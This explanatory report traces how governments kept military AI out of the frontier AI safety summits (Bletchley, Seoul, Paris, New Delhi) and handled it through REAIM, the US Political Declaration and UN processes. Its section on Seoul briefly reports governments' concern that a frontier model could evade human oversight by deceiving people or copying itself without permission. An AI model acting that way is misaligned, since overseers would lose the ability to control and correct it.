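# The separation of military AI from the frontier AI safety summits

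## The AI summits and the separate meetings on military AI

Governments discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) at one series of international meetings and the use of AI by armed forces at another. Both series held a summit in February 2026. Delegations met in A Coruña, in north-western Spain, on 4 and 5 February to discuss military AI. Two weeks later, on 18 and 19 February, heads of state, ministers and officials met in New Delhi to discuss most other uses of AI.

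The A Coruña meeting was the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The hosts counted more than 80 delegations and over 1,500 registered participants, according to *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, by Horowitz and Kahn, reports that 35 states endorsed the final document at the close. Neither the United States nor China was among them. The ministry's list of endorsers, *A Coruña Declaration*, later grew to 45.

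The New Delhi declaration drew 88 endorsements, including those of the United States and China, as Bhavsar reported in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The 88 include international organisations, so the two totals are not exactly comparable. Published dates for the summit vary. India's electronics and IT ministry gives 18–19 February in Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, while The Week's *Switzerland to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) gives 16–20 February, which presumably includes the wider programme around the two summit days.

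Largely the same governments take part in the AI summits and the meetings on military AI, so these are not rival meetings held by two camps of countries. South Korea held an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and a REAIM summit in the same city four months later. The United Kingdom, which began the AI summits, co-hosted that REAIM summit. Of the four countries that have hosted an AI summit, the United Kingdom, South Korea and France are on the list of A Coruña endorsers, and India is not.

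The United Nations (UN) also separates military AI from the governance of civilian AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes this as "a clear separation". In June 2026 states spent three days in Geneva exchanging views on military AI. By 6 July delegates were in Geneva again for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). The Dialogue's mandate covers only non-military uses.

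### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the British officials who prepared the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and had to decide what it would cover. A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that companies or governments can build into many products. A narrow system, by contrast, does one job, such as reading number plates. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. Bruun and colleagues still use nearly the same wording in 2026, although different models now qualify, since the standard rises whenever a developer releases a better one.

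The British officials chose to focus the summit on two risks, misuse and loss of control. Misuse risk is the risk that a person or group uses a model to do serious harm, for example to prepare a biological weapon or to attack the computers that run a power grid. Loss-of-control risk is the risk that an AI system acts against human intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct it.

Military use does not fit neatly into this scheme. A soldier who uses a model under orders and within the law is not obviously misusing it, and the British guidance referred in particular to misuse by non-state actors. But loss of control could clearly happen in a military system, and the states that met in A Coruña listed it among the risks in the summit's final document, REAIM (2026).

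In military discussions, an autonomous weapon system is one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. A decision-support system analyses information or proposes options to a commander, who makes the decision. Diplomats assess both against international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of armed conflict, including who and what a force may attack.

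### Why one model can serve a company and an army

Developers train a general-purpose model on a very large and mixed body of text, often with images and computer code, until it can summarise, translate, answer or rewrite most things that people put into words. They don't have to build it for a particular task, because the user sets the task by writing an instruction and attaching some material.

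Suppose a sales manager pastes a customer's messages into a language model and asks for a polite reply offering a later delivery date. An intelligence officer pastes in thirty patrol reports and asks for half a page on what has changed along a stretch of road since Monday. Both times, the model picks out what is relevant to the request and writes a short passage for a particular reader. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, could be identical in both cases.

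Civilian and military uses of the same model differ in the documents, the computer network, the safeguards and, above all, what people do with the answer. A clumsy email loses a firm a little goodwill, whereas a commander deciding where to strike may rely on a summary that omits the one report mentioning a school beside the road. An army can also adapt the model, for instance by training it further on military material. The military version then differs from the civilian one, but a weakness in the original may still appear in both.

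States are considering such uses. Bruun and colleagues report that when the UN secretary-general asked for views on military AI in areas other than autonomous weapons, governments listed intelligence and reconnaissance work that supports commanders' decisions, along with logistics, training and strategic analysis. But much military AI has little to do with frontier models. Software that recognises one type of vehicle in a drone's camera feed, for example, is a narrow system, and a summit on frontier AI would have little to contribute on it. Civilian and military discussions of narrow systems are fairly easy to keep apart, because the builder usually knows who the customer is. This is harder with general-purpose models, whose developers may be selling to both civilian and military customers.

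### The two tracks from 2023 to 2026

In this report, the "summit track" means the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, along with their declarations, company commitments and scientific report. The "military track" is more scattered. It includes REAIM, the UN General Assembly's resolutions on military AI, and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023. It also includes the talks on autonomous weapons held by a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the "CCW expert group").

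The dates of the first three AI summits below come from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency. Those of the first two REAIM summits come from GCSP's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026), and the 2026 dates of the weapons talks come from Reaching Critical Will's *2026 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*. Bruun and colleagues are the source for most of the other UN entries.

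| Date | Track | Host or body | Type of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Military | Netherlands (REAIM, The Hague) | Call to action |
| February 2023 | Military | United States (Political Declaration; published text dated 9 November 2023) | Declaration |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Summit | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | Declaration |
| December 2023 | Military | UN General Assembly | Resolution |
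| 21–22 May 2024 | Summit | South Korea (Seoul) | Declaration; company commitments |
| September 2024 | Military | South Korea and four co-hosts (REAIM, Seoul) | Blueprint for action |
| December 2024 | Military | UN General Assembly | Two resolutions |
| January 2025 | Summit | United Kingdom (publisher) | Scientific report |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Summit | France, with India (Paris) | Declaration; separate declaration on weapon systems |
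| 12–13 May 2025 | Military | UN General Assembly (New York) | Consultations |
| June 2025 | Military | UN secretary-general | Report |
| December 2025 | Military | UN General Assembly | Two resolutions |
| 4–5 February 2026 | Military | Spain (REAIM, A Coruña) | "Pathways to Action" |
| 18–19 February 2026 | Summit | India (New Delhi) | Declaration |
| 15–17 June 2026 | Military | UN (Geneva) | Informal exchanges |
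| 4 September 2026 | Military | CCW expert group (Geneva) | Final report |
| 16–20 November 2026 | Military | CCW Review Conference | Decision due on the expert group's future |

The military track is the older of the two. REAIM began some nine months before Bletchley, and the talks on autonomous weapons go back more than a decade, so military AI already had its own forums by the time of the first AI summit. The separation has not been complete, since a text on human control of weapons came out of the AI summit in Paris. Chance had a lot to do with the two February 2026 summits falling so close together, because Spain had planned its summit for September 2025 but postponed it.

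### Who runs the meetings, and what they can bind

Technology and digital ministries usually lead the summit track. In Britain, the science, innovation and technology secretary and two representatives of the prime minister began the preparations for Bletchley. In India, the electronics and IT ministry issued the official account of the New Delhi declaration. The Swiss government has put its department for environment, transport, energy and communications in charge of the next summit, in close cooperation with the foreign affairs department, according to *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

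Foreign and defence ministries lead the military track. Spain's foreign and defence ministries jointly organised the A Coruña summit, and Kenya's defence ministry speaks for the next REAIM summit. Technology officials also take part. Spain's digital ministry collaborated on A Coruña, and Kenya's special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, announced the Kenyan summit on the defence minister's behalf. Because foreign ministries take part in both the military and the AI safety meetings, diplomats are probably the government officials best placed to compare the two sets of papers.

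Almost none of the outputs are binding. Horowitz and Kahn describe the REAIM documents as unenforceable, and in A Coruña the states only "invite" governments, industry and others to act. The principles agreed in New Delhi are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, and General Assembly resolutions on subjects like these are recommendations. The company commitments aren't binding either. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen developers of frontier models promised, among other things, to publish frameworks for severe risks before the Paris summit. After the deadline, a civil-society tracker cited by ITU listed six firms as having fully met the commitments, four as having partly met them, and six as having fallen short.

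One body on the list, the CCW expert group, could still lead to binding law. From 2024 to 2026 its task was to formulate elements of an international instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding beforehand whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the UN transcript of the presentation to the Review Conference's preparatory committee. Its mandate covers only weapons, so it does not extend to an officer's use of a general-purpose model to summarise patrol reports, at least until the model becomes part of a system that selects and engages targets itself.

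### The meetings of 2027

Governments have already arranged the next meetings on both tracks, again separately. Switzerland will host the fifth AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

The fourth REAIM summit will take place in Nairobi and will be the first held in Africa. Harjani (2026) explains in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* that a fourth summit was in some doubt after A Coruña, where support had fallen from the roughly 60 states that endorsed each of the earlier documents. Kenya's Ministry of Defence originally gave the dates as 7–8 April 2027 in *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027*. In October 2026 the ministry gave 14–15 April instead, in *Kenya Champions Responsible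 Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*. Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026) also gives the new dates.

For at least one more year, then, the two subjects will have different hosts, lead ministries and final texts, with the meetings about ten weeks apart. This report covers how governments separated the subjects in their agendas, declarations and laws, and why they did so, using their stated reasons where they gave them and commentators' inferences where they didn't. It also covers the problems the separation causes when a company and an army can use the same model, but the people who examine it for one set of dangers are not the people who discuss the other.

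## How the summits left military use out

The British officials who prepared the Bletchley Park summit never had to exclude military AI by name. Their short scope paper, last updated the day before the summit opened, began with a broad definition of AI safety. It said safety was best considered as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, deliberate or accidental, to anyone from a single person to a whole nation. A faulty AI summary that led an air force to bomb the wrong building would cause such a harm. The UK government then narrowed the subject until it included very little of what armed forces do with AI.

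### How the scope paper narrowed the subject

The officials first limited the scope by type of AI. They chose frontier models, which left out the narrow systems that probably made up most of the AI that armed forces were using in 2023. They made an exception for "specific narrow AI" that might have dangerous capabilities. A target-recognition program could arguably have qualified, though nothing in the paper suggests they had one in mind.

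The officials then chose two of the harms that frontier models might cause, misuse and loss of control. In their examples of misuse, AI helps a "bad actor" with a biological or cyber-attack, or with interfering in a critical system. Further down, they wrote of the need to "combat misuse of models by non-state actors". That phrase covers a criminal gang that uses a model to attack a power grid, but not a hostile state's cyber unit that does the same. The officials used it once, in a sentence about why governments needed to talk, and not in their definition of misuse. They may have meant it as an example rather than a limit.

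The summit's choice of risks explains why it would not discuss how a lawful army picks its targets, but not why the officials said nothing about losing control of a military system. They described loss of control as a risk from advanced systems in general and did not limit it to particular operators. A navy that lets a frontier model run part of its computer network faces that risk just as a bank does.

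The officials left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing international processes and national policy, because they thought these could best deal with such harms and did not want to duplicate the work. They named the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, and the Global Partnership on AI. They also named the Council of Europe, which was then negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. None of these is a forum for military AI. REAIM and the talks on autonomous weapons already existed, but the officials mentioned neither, and the text of the paper never mentions armed forces, defence or weapons.

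In August 2023 the Labour MP Darren Jones predicted in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* that "the military aspect will be off the agenda" if China attended. He thought China should attend.

### The Declaration and the roundtables

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the summit's main political text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They included every country that has hosted a REAIM summit or agreed to host one: the Netherlands and South Korea, which organised the first together, and Spain and Kenya, the hosts of later ones. Ukraine and Israel, both at war in November 2023, also attended.

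The Declaration nevertheless does not mention military use. Its list of areas where AI is already deployed includes housing, employment, health and justice.

But the governments did not explicitly exclude military use from the Declaration either. They described the risks at the frontier as "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", without the scope paper's words about non-state actors, which taken literally covers misuse by a government. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, which both matter to armed forces, and they agreed to keep working on such risks in existing forums and at future summits. Nothing in the Declaration would have prevented a later host from discussing a state's use of a frontier model in a cyber-attack.

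The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the eight roundtables held on 1 November. Technology ministers, scientists and researchers from outside government chaired them, and none of the chairs came from a defence ministry. None of the summaries refers to military use.

The roundtable on misuse, led by Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, concluded that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated bad actors to carry out cyber-attacks or design biological or chemical weapons. The concern was that people outside government might acquire weapons they could not build before. The roundtable's summary did not cover what governments might do with the same help.

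In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank, then a senior fellow at the Washington think tank, observed that the discussion of cybersecurity "seems to be limited to the threat from non-state actors". He pointed out that people working on AI and cybersecurity in Washington were worried about China, and about theft from AI laboratories in particular. Based on the published summaries, he suggested that the difference was linked to Britain's decision to invite China, since raising a dispute between rivals would have been awkward after the invitation. If he is right, the summit left out not only military use but also hostile acts by states that fall well short of war, such as espionage.

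The roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, came closest to the subject of the military meetings. Its participants thought existing models were fairly easy to control, because they needed human prompts and generally failed when they had to plan over time. But they agreed that, in the future, "there are decisions that should not be handed to an AI system". Diplomats in Geneva had been arguing for years about whether the decision to kill someone is one of them. The summary gives no examples, so it is unclear whether anyone at the roundtable was thinking of weapons.

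Other proposals would also have looked different with military users in mind. The scientists' roundtable wanted "non-removable off switches" on AI systems. These are a sensible precaution for a power station but more awkward on a weapon, because the enemy would also try to reach the switch. The roundtable on AI in society suggested that governments could use public procurement to put their evaluation methods into practice. Defence ministries are large public buyers, but the summary does not mention them specifically.

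### A sentence in the Chair's Summary

*Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK Government, 2023), the British government's ten-page account as host, first mentions military AI on its eighth page. The government reported that military use was "not the main subject of discussion on either day", but that participants had noted it as a further risk. The United Kingdom and other nations therefore welcomed the REAIM summit held in February 2023.

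Somebody at Bletchley did raise the subject, but the government did not record who it was or what they proposed. It put its sentence on the subject in a passage about current harms such as disinformation, crime and discrimination, rather than with the risks of frontier models. That placement suggests that the hosts saw military AI, like bias, as an existing problem that already had a forum.

Yet some ideas elsewhere in the summary would have suited a discussion of military systems well. Participants talked about testing AI where people use it, because some risks depend on the setting. They suggested that governments could limit how often a machine may fail or surprise its users. They also wanted an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure "or equivalent use cases", but did not specify which use cases were equivalent.

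The British papers set out a subject that military AI did not fit, and then acknowledge in one sentence that someone had brought it up anyway. Drone Wars UK, a British campaign group, has said that the summit "ruled out" military applications, but there is no such ruling in the scope paper, the Declaration, the roundtable summaries, the Chair's Summary or the host's statement on model testing. The practical effect was much the same, since delegates spent the two days on other things. But "ruled out" implies that a minister took and announced a decision, which Parliament could then have asked the minister to defend.

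In a debate on 19 April 2024, a member of the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems said the Bletchley summit was a welcome initiative, "but it did not cover defence" (Parallel Parliament, *Friday 19th April 2024*, 2024). The committee wanted Britain to take the lead in international talks on autonomous weapons and complained that the summit had not helped with this.

The UK Ministry of Defence had answered the committee's report two months before the debate, in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024). The ministry called AI a set of "general-purpose enabling technologies" and said its own spending on AI was very hard to add up, because AI is usually one part of a larger system. It gave the example of a smartphone, where the AI inside would be hard to price. The summit's organisers described frontier models in a similar way, as tools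 that can go into almost anything.

The ministry also warned that adversaries might "misuse" advanced AI. It plainly meant states, because it mentioned Russia's action in Ukraine a few pages later. Within four months, technology officials had written about misuse by non-state actors, and defence officials in the same government had written about misuse by hostile powers.

Arms control researchers separated the meetings less sharply than the British hosts did. SIPRI groups REAIM and the AI Safety Summit together as forums that governments created in 2023, when they came to see that AI could affect peace and security in ways unrelated to autonomous weapons. Until then, according to SIPRI, diplomats had discussed AI only in the weapons talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On this view, the Bletchley summit was part of the wider debate on international security from the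 start, even though its hosts kept armed forces off the agenda.

### Security agencies as testers

National security was much more prominent on the second day, 2 November, when the hosts ran two sessions at once. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired one for a small group of like-minded governments and leading AI companies. Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan chaired the other for ministers from all 28 countries, including China, and it led to an agreement to produce a scientific report on frontier AI.

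Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, explained the arrangement to MPs six days later (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He said the British had always planned Sunak's session without China, so China had not refused to join it. He called this more a matter of jurisdiction than of disagreement, because Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western companies did not serve customers inside it, which left little for the two sides to test together.

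Jurisdiction cannot fully explain who took part in the smaller session. Brazil, India and Kenya were at Bletchley, and people in all three countries could use Western models, but none of the three was in that session. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement that came out of it, lists the participants as the G7 countries, the European Union, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. Clifford's other reason fits this list better. He told the MPs that these countries had "aligned values and long-standing security co-operation", and that the testing they had in mind was quite intrusive.

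In the smaller session, nine companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to let governments test their next models before release. Clifford said the governments' side would include "national security actors". He said the tests would look for the most extreme risks, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a large cyber-attack or plan a biological one from start to finish.

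Clifford gave two reasons for involving the state. Private companies didn't know enough about the worst biological and cyber threats to test for them properly, and they were under growing pressure to hurry. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, but Clifford doubted that it could resist releasing its next model early. The agreement was not binding, and he admitted that in theory the companies could abandon it the next day.

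The AI Safety Institute was already linked to the security agencies. Emran Mian, the senior official who gave evidence beside Clifford, told the committee that the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was on the advisory board of the taskforce that had become the institute. He also said the institute would publish less about its work on the most sensitive capabilities.

The security services thus took part in the summit as testers of AI models. The statement on testing describes national security as something a model might endanger, and tests as a way to find out whether it does. It does not mention armed forces as customers. The participants accepted that "deployers and users" share responsibility for using frontier AI safely. That would include a defence ministry that buys a model, but they did not mention one.

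Clifford's definition of safety helps to explain why the summits did not examine the users. He told the committee that safety meant asking what powerful systems can do, who should have access to them, and whether their actions match the user's intentions. If an officer asks a model to help plan an attack on a village and the model does exactly what the officer wants, there is a problem under this definition only if someone decides that the officer's army should not have the model at all. The definition does not cover whether the attack is lawful, which is the question that diplomats in the military track would raise first.

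The testers' access to the models was also better suited to assessing civilian use than military use. Clifford said the institute had not asked for the models' weights because it needed "access in the form that the public will have". If customers could train a model further on their own data, the institute should test it with that option switched on. This is a reasonable way to find out what a terrorist could do with a publicly available model. It is less useful for assessing what an army could do with a model on a closed network after training it on military documents or changing its safeguards, because the public never receives that version.

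The MPs did not pursue any of this. They put 103 numbered questions to Clifford and Mian, on subjects including bias, deepfakes, access to the developers' models, the powers of the Information Commissioner and whether machines could become sentient, but none about defence or the armed forces. The closest anyone came was Clifford's remark, in his answer on sentience, that a person killed by a "killer robot" would not care whether the robot was sentient, and nobody followed it up. The committee questioning them oversees the technology department, while a different committee oversees the Ministry of Defence, so Parliament too handled the two subjects separately.

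### Seoul

One MP asked Clifford whether the next summits would focus on safety. He replied that the hosts would decide, although South Korea and France had agreed to host on the understanding that it was the AI safety summit.

South Korea and the United Kingdom, the hosts of the May 2024 summit, kept fairly close to the Bletchley agenda. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that governments recognised a frontier model might one day be able "to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The governments promised to work with companies on safeguards.

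The British account of the outcome also refers to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention as relevant international law. At Bletchley, the people who might make such weapons had been described as "bad actors", but these treaties bind states, including their armies. The summit track therefore touched on law that applies to governments, though only for weapons the treaties already forbid. Delegates could agree that nobody should use AI to help make nerve gas without addressing how an army may use AI within the law.

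The sixteen companies that signed commitments in Seoul promised frameworks for handling severe risks. A developer uses such a framework to assess what its model could do if people misused it or lost control of it. The developer can do this without deciding whether, or on what terms, to sell the model to a defence ministry.

Defense Priorities, an American think tank that argues for a more restrained foreign policy, criticised the summit a month later. It called military AI "the elephant in the room" and said any discussion of AI safety had to include plans for regulating it. Its main example was Lavender, a program that Israeli forces reportedly used to identify suspected militants in Gaza.

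Lavender is an odd choice for this argument. According to press reports, it scored people on how likely they were to be militants. That makes it a narrow system, which a summit on frontier models could have left out under the ordinary terms of its agenda. The example is a good reason for governments to discuss military AI somewhere, as they did at the second REAIM summit that September. To justify changing the AI summits themselves, the critics would have needed a case in which an army used a general-purpose model of the kind the governments in Seoul were discussing.

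### Paris and New Delhi

France gave military AI a place at its February 2025 summit, but not on the main agenda. On 10 February, the first of the summit's two days, the French defence ministry held the Military Talks at the École Militaire, a complex of military colleges in Paris. The summit also produced a declaration on keeping human control over AI-enabled weapons, separate from its main statement.

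Because there were two texts, governments could decide on each separately. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the main statement, but that alone does not show where they stood on human control of weapons. Signing the weapons declaration also did not commit a government to the main statement. The negotiators of the main text could finish it without settling anything about arms. France had brought both subjects to the same city in the same week but kept them in separate documents, under different ministries.

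The weapons declaration also covered a fairly small part of military AI, and the CCW expert group was already working on human control of weapons. The arrangement in Paris changed little for the intelligence officer with the patrol reports, who might be using the same language model that civilian delegates were discussing across town.

By this time the hosts could no longer explain the absence of military AI by the narrow scope of Bletchley. The "AI Safety Summit" had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris and the "AI Impact Summit" in India, and its subject had grown from misuse and loss of control to include almost any civilian use of AI a government might raise. The British summit in 2023 had left out many other subjects along with military use, at least on paper, but India's left out almost nothing else.

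The Indian summit, unlike the French one, produced no companion text on weapons. Governments that wanted to discuss military AI had just had the chance to do so in A Coruña.

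## What the military AI meetings have agreed

The text that governments endorsed in A Coruña was the third from a REAIM summit and the most specific so far. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, the Netherlands started the summits because it wanted governments to discuss more than autonomous weapons and to include companies and researchers. The summits were open to every state except Russia, which the organisers did not invite because of its invasion of Ukraine. Meanwhile, the United States promoted its own declaration, and the Netherlands and South Korea took the issue of military AI to the UN General Assembly.

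None of the results creates new legal duties, so their value depends on what governments promised and on whether those promises still apply when an army buys a language model from a company instead of building its own system.

### The three REAIM texts

The first two summits mainly sought a common understanding of what military AI could do and what could go wrong. Governments endorsed a call to action at The Hague in February 2023 and a blueprint for action in Seoul in September 2024. About 60 states supported each text. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) describes the blueprint as a broad outline of the main effects of military AI and the need to use it responsibly.

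China endorsed the call to action at The Hague in 2023 but declined the blueprint in Seoul in 2024, according to Just Security, while the United States endorsed both. In A Coruña, the United States opted out for the first time and China for the second. Press reports tend to blur China's position. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military*, a Reuters story, treats the 2023 and 2024 summits together and gives their supporters as around 60 nations, "excluding China but including the US", which is true only of Seoul.

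The A Coruña text contains 20 principles. The states that backed it affirmed that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command and control. They stressed risk assessments, robust testing, and training for the people who operate military AI. They also encouraged governments to share information on how they supervise military AI at home "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide how much to reveal.

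Of the 85 states at the summit, 35 endorsed the principles on 5 February, and Just Security counted 39 endorsements in its article on the summit. Those that endorsed the principles on the day included Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, which was at war. The United States, China, Russia and Israel did not endorse them.

The absent governments gave no official reasons. Just Security connects their absence with the more detailed text. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. This explanation fits the United States better than China, which had already turned down the much vaguer blueprint. Even for the United States, it may not be the main reason. The American government had changed since the Seoul summit, and in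 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one the year before.

Delegates also told Reuters that some countries hesitated to sign joint agreements because relations between Washington and its European allies were tense and hard to predict. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do.

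For an army that buys its AI, the most useful part of the A Coruña text is probably its advice on procurement. The states recommended sound policies, doctrines and buying procedures, including steps to test, evaluate, verify and validate a system. The summit's opening panel, however, contrasted fast AI development with slow military purchasing, and one of its recommendations was to shorten the buying process. Just Security objects that the process takes time because its purpose is to establish that a system is safe and fit for service. That seems right about the checks themselves, though presumably some of the delay has other causes. If an army takes three years to approve a language model, the developer may have replaced it long before then.

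Neither Just Security nor Reuters reports a principle on general-purpose models. The closest link to the Bletchley agenda is the mention of loss of control among the risks.

### The Political Declaration

The United States unveiled its Political Declaration on 16 February 2023 at the REAIM summit in The Hague. On 1 November, the day the Bletchley summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it. The number grew over the following days, according to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023). Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the Declaration, while Chris Jenks, a law-of-war adviser to the US Army, did not. They wrote partly to promote the Declaration, but their commentary on each paragraph explains much that the short text leaves open.

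The Declaration covers much more than weapons. The endorsing states described AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as drawing conclusions or generating recommendations. They included tasks that "remain purely in the digital realm" (*Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, 2023, archived by AGORA).

The states did not list particular uses, but Steene and Jenks read "military AI capabilities" as including decision-support systems and software that combines intelligence data, as well as systems for payroll, accounting and recruitment. An army's language model would therefore qualify whether it summarised patrol reports or answered soldiers' questions about their pay.

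The states agreed on ten measures, lettered A to J. They should make sure their armed forces adopt the principles (A) and use AI in line with international law, for instance through legal reviews (B). Under B they should also consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians. Steene and Jenks take this to mean protection beyond what the law requires.

Several measures concern the people in charge. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications" (C). The American model for this is a Pentagon directive under which senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Relevant personnel should take appropriate care (E), and anyone who uses a system or approves its use should have enough training to understand its abilities and limits (G).

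The training is meant to counter automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendations without thinking. The bias could matter more with a good model than with a poor one, because an officer who has read two hundred accurate summaries will probably check the next one less carefully.

States should minimise unintended bias (D) and design each system for explicit, well-defined uses (H). The drafters wrote "unintended" because armed forces may want some bias. Steene and Jenks give the example of a personnel system set up to promote more people from air defence or the military police.

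States should also ensure that their own "relevant defense personnel" can audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a system (F). Steene and Jenks add that F does not require anyone outside a state's defence establishment to be able to understand or audit any of these. The measure would therefore give a civilian AI safety institute no access, although a government could grant it.

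The remaining measures deal with testing and failure. States should test AI rigorously, within its well-defined uses and throughout its life (I). If a system keeps learning or updating, they should check that its critical safety features have not degraded. They should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways (J). Steene and Jenks explain that testing and safeguards should be stricter where a failure would do more damage. Their example of a safeguard is automatic equipment that monitors a space rocket during launch and can destroy it faster than a person could react.

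The endorsers promised to make their commitment public, to release "appropriate information" about how they were carrying it out, and to keep meeting. The United States planned to convene them regularly from early 2024. Just Security reports that the United States has since suspended its efforts on the Declaration, despite considerable support among like-minded states.

The suspension leaves the group without the government that convened it, but does not in itself cancel any state's endorsement, because each state made promises about its own forces. The states had agreed to refine the ten measures and add others as they saw fit, and the group's meetings were the obvious place to add one on general-purpose models.

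### The General Assembly's resolutions

South Korea and the Netherlands also sponsor the UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI in the military domain. The Assembly adopted the first, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (resolution 79/239), on 24 December 2024. It affirms that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies throughout the life cycle of AI capabilities and of "the systems they enable in the military domain". The Assembly also asked the secretary-general to collect the views of states and others and to write a report, which Bruun and colleagues describe as the first by a secretary-general on military AI.

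The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the resolution provides for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, followed by a factual summary for the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) calls these exchanges the second stage of the process that began with the 2024 resolution.

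The committee had approved the text by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, as Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records. The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution. This time it voted no, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation said the resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The resolution committed governments to little more than three days of talks, so the United States seems to have objected more to the UN as the forum than to anything the text required of armies.

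The committee held recorded votes on 49 of its 63 texts in that session, according to the United Nations. Mexico's new resolution on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons divided governments much more, passing by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina and Burundi voted against it. Three months later Britain and France endorsed the principles in A Coruña, so they were evidently willing to accept general guidance on responsible use, though not this UN text on nuclear weapons.

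The table sets the REAIM texts beside the 2025 committee vote on military AI.

| Text | Support | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Not invited |
| Military AI resolution, First Committee, 2025 | 163 for, 5 against, 5 abstentions | Against | For | Against |
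| Principles, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 states on the day, 45 later | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Not invited |

Voting for a resolution commits a government to less than endorsing 20 principles for its own forces does, so the totals are not directly comparable. The table shows that China has continued to support a UN process while not endorsing the last two REAIM texts. The United States moved from supporting both to supporting neither.

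### The UN discussions of 2026

The Geneva exchanges went ahead in June 2026 without the United States. Much of the discussion concerned software that helps people choose targets or courses of action. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) gives the example of the Maven Smart System, which American forces used to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026.

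Many participants worried that military AI systems speed up decisions in combat and leave less time for human judgement. They thought this could lead to unintended escalation and unnecessary civilian deaths. Some also warned about AI in nuclear command and control, and many insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

States discussed proposals ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Klare reports that the participants reached no consensus on measures but largely agreed that further talks would be useful.

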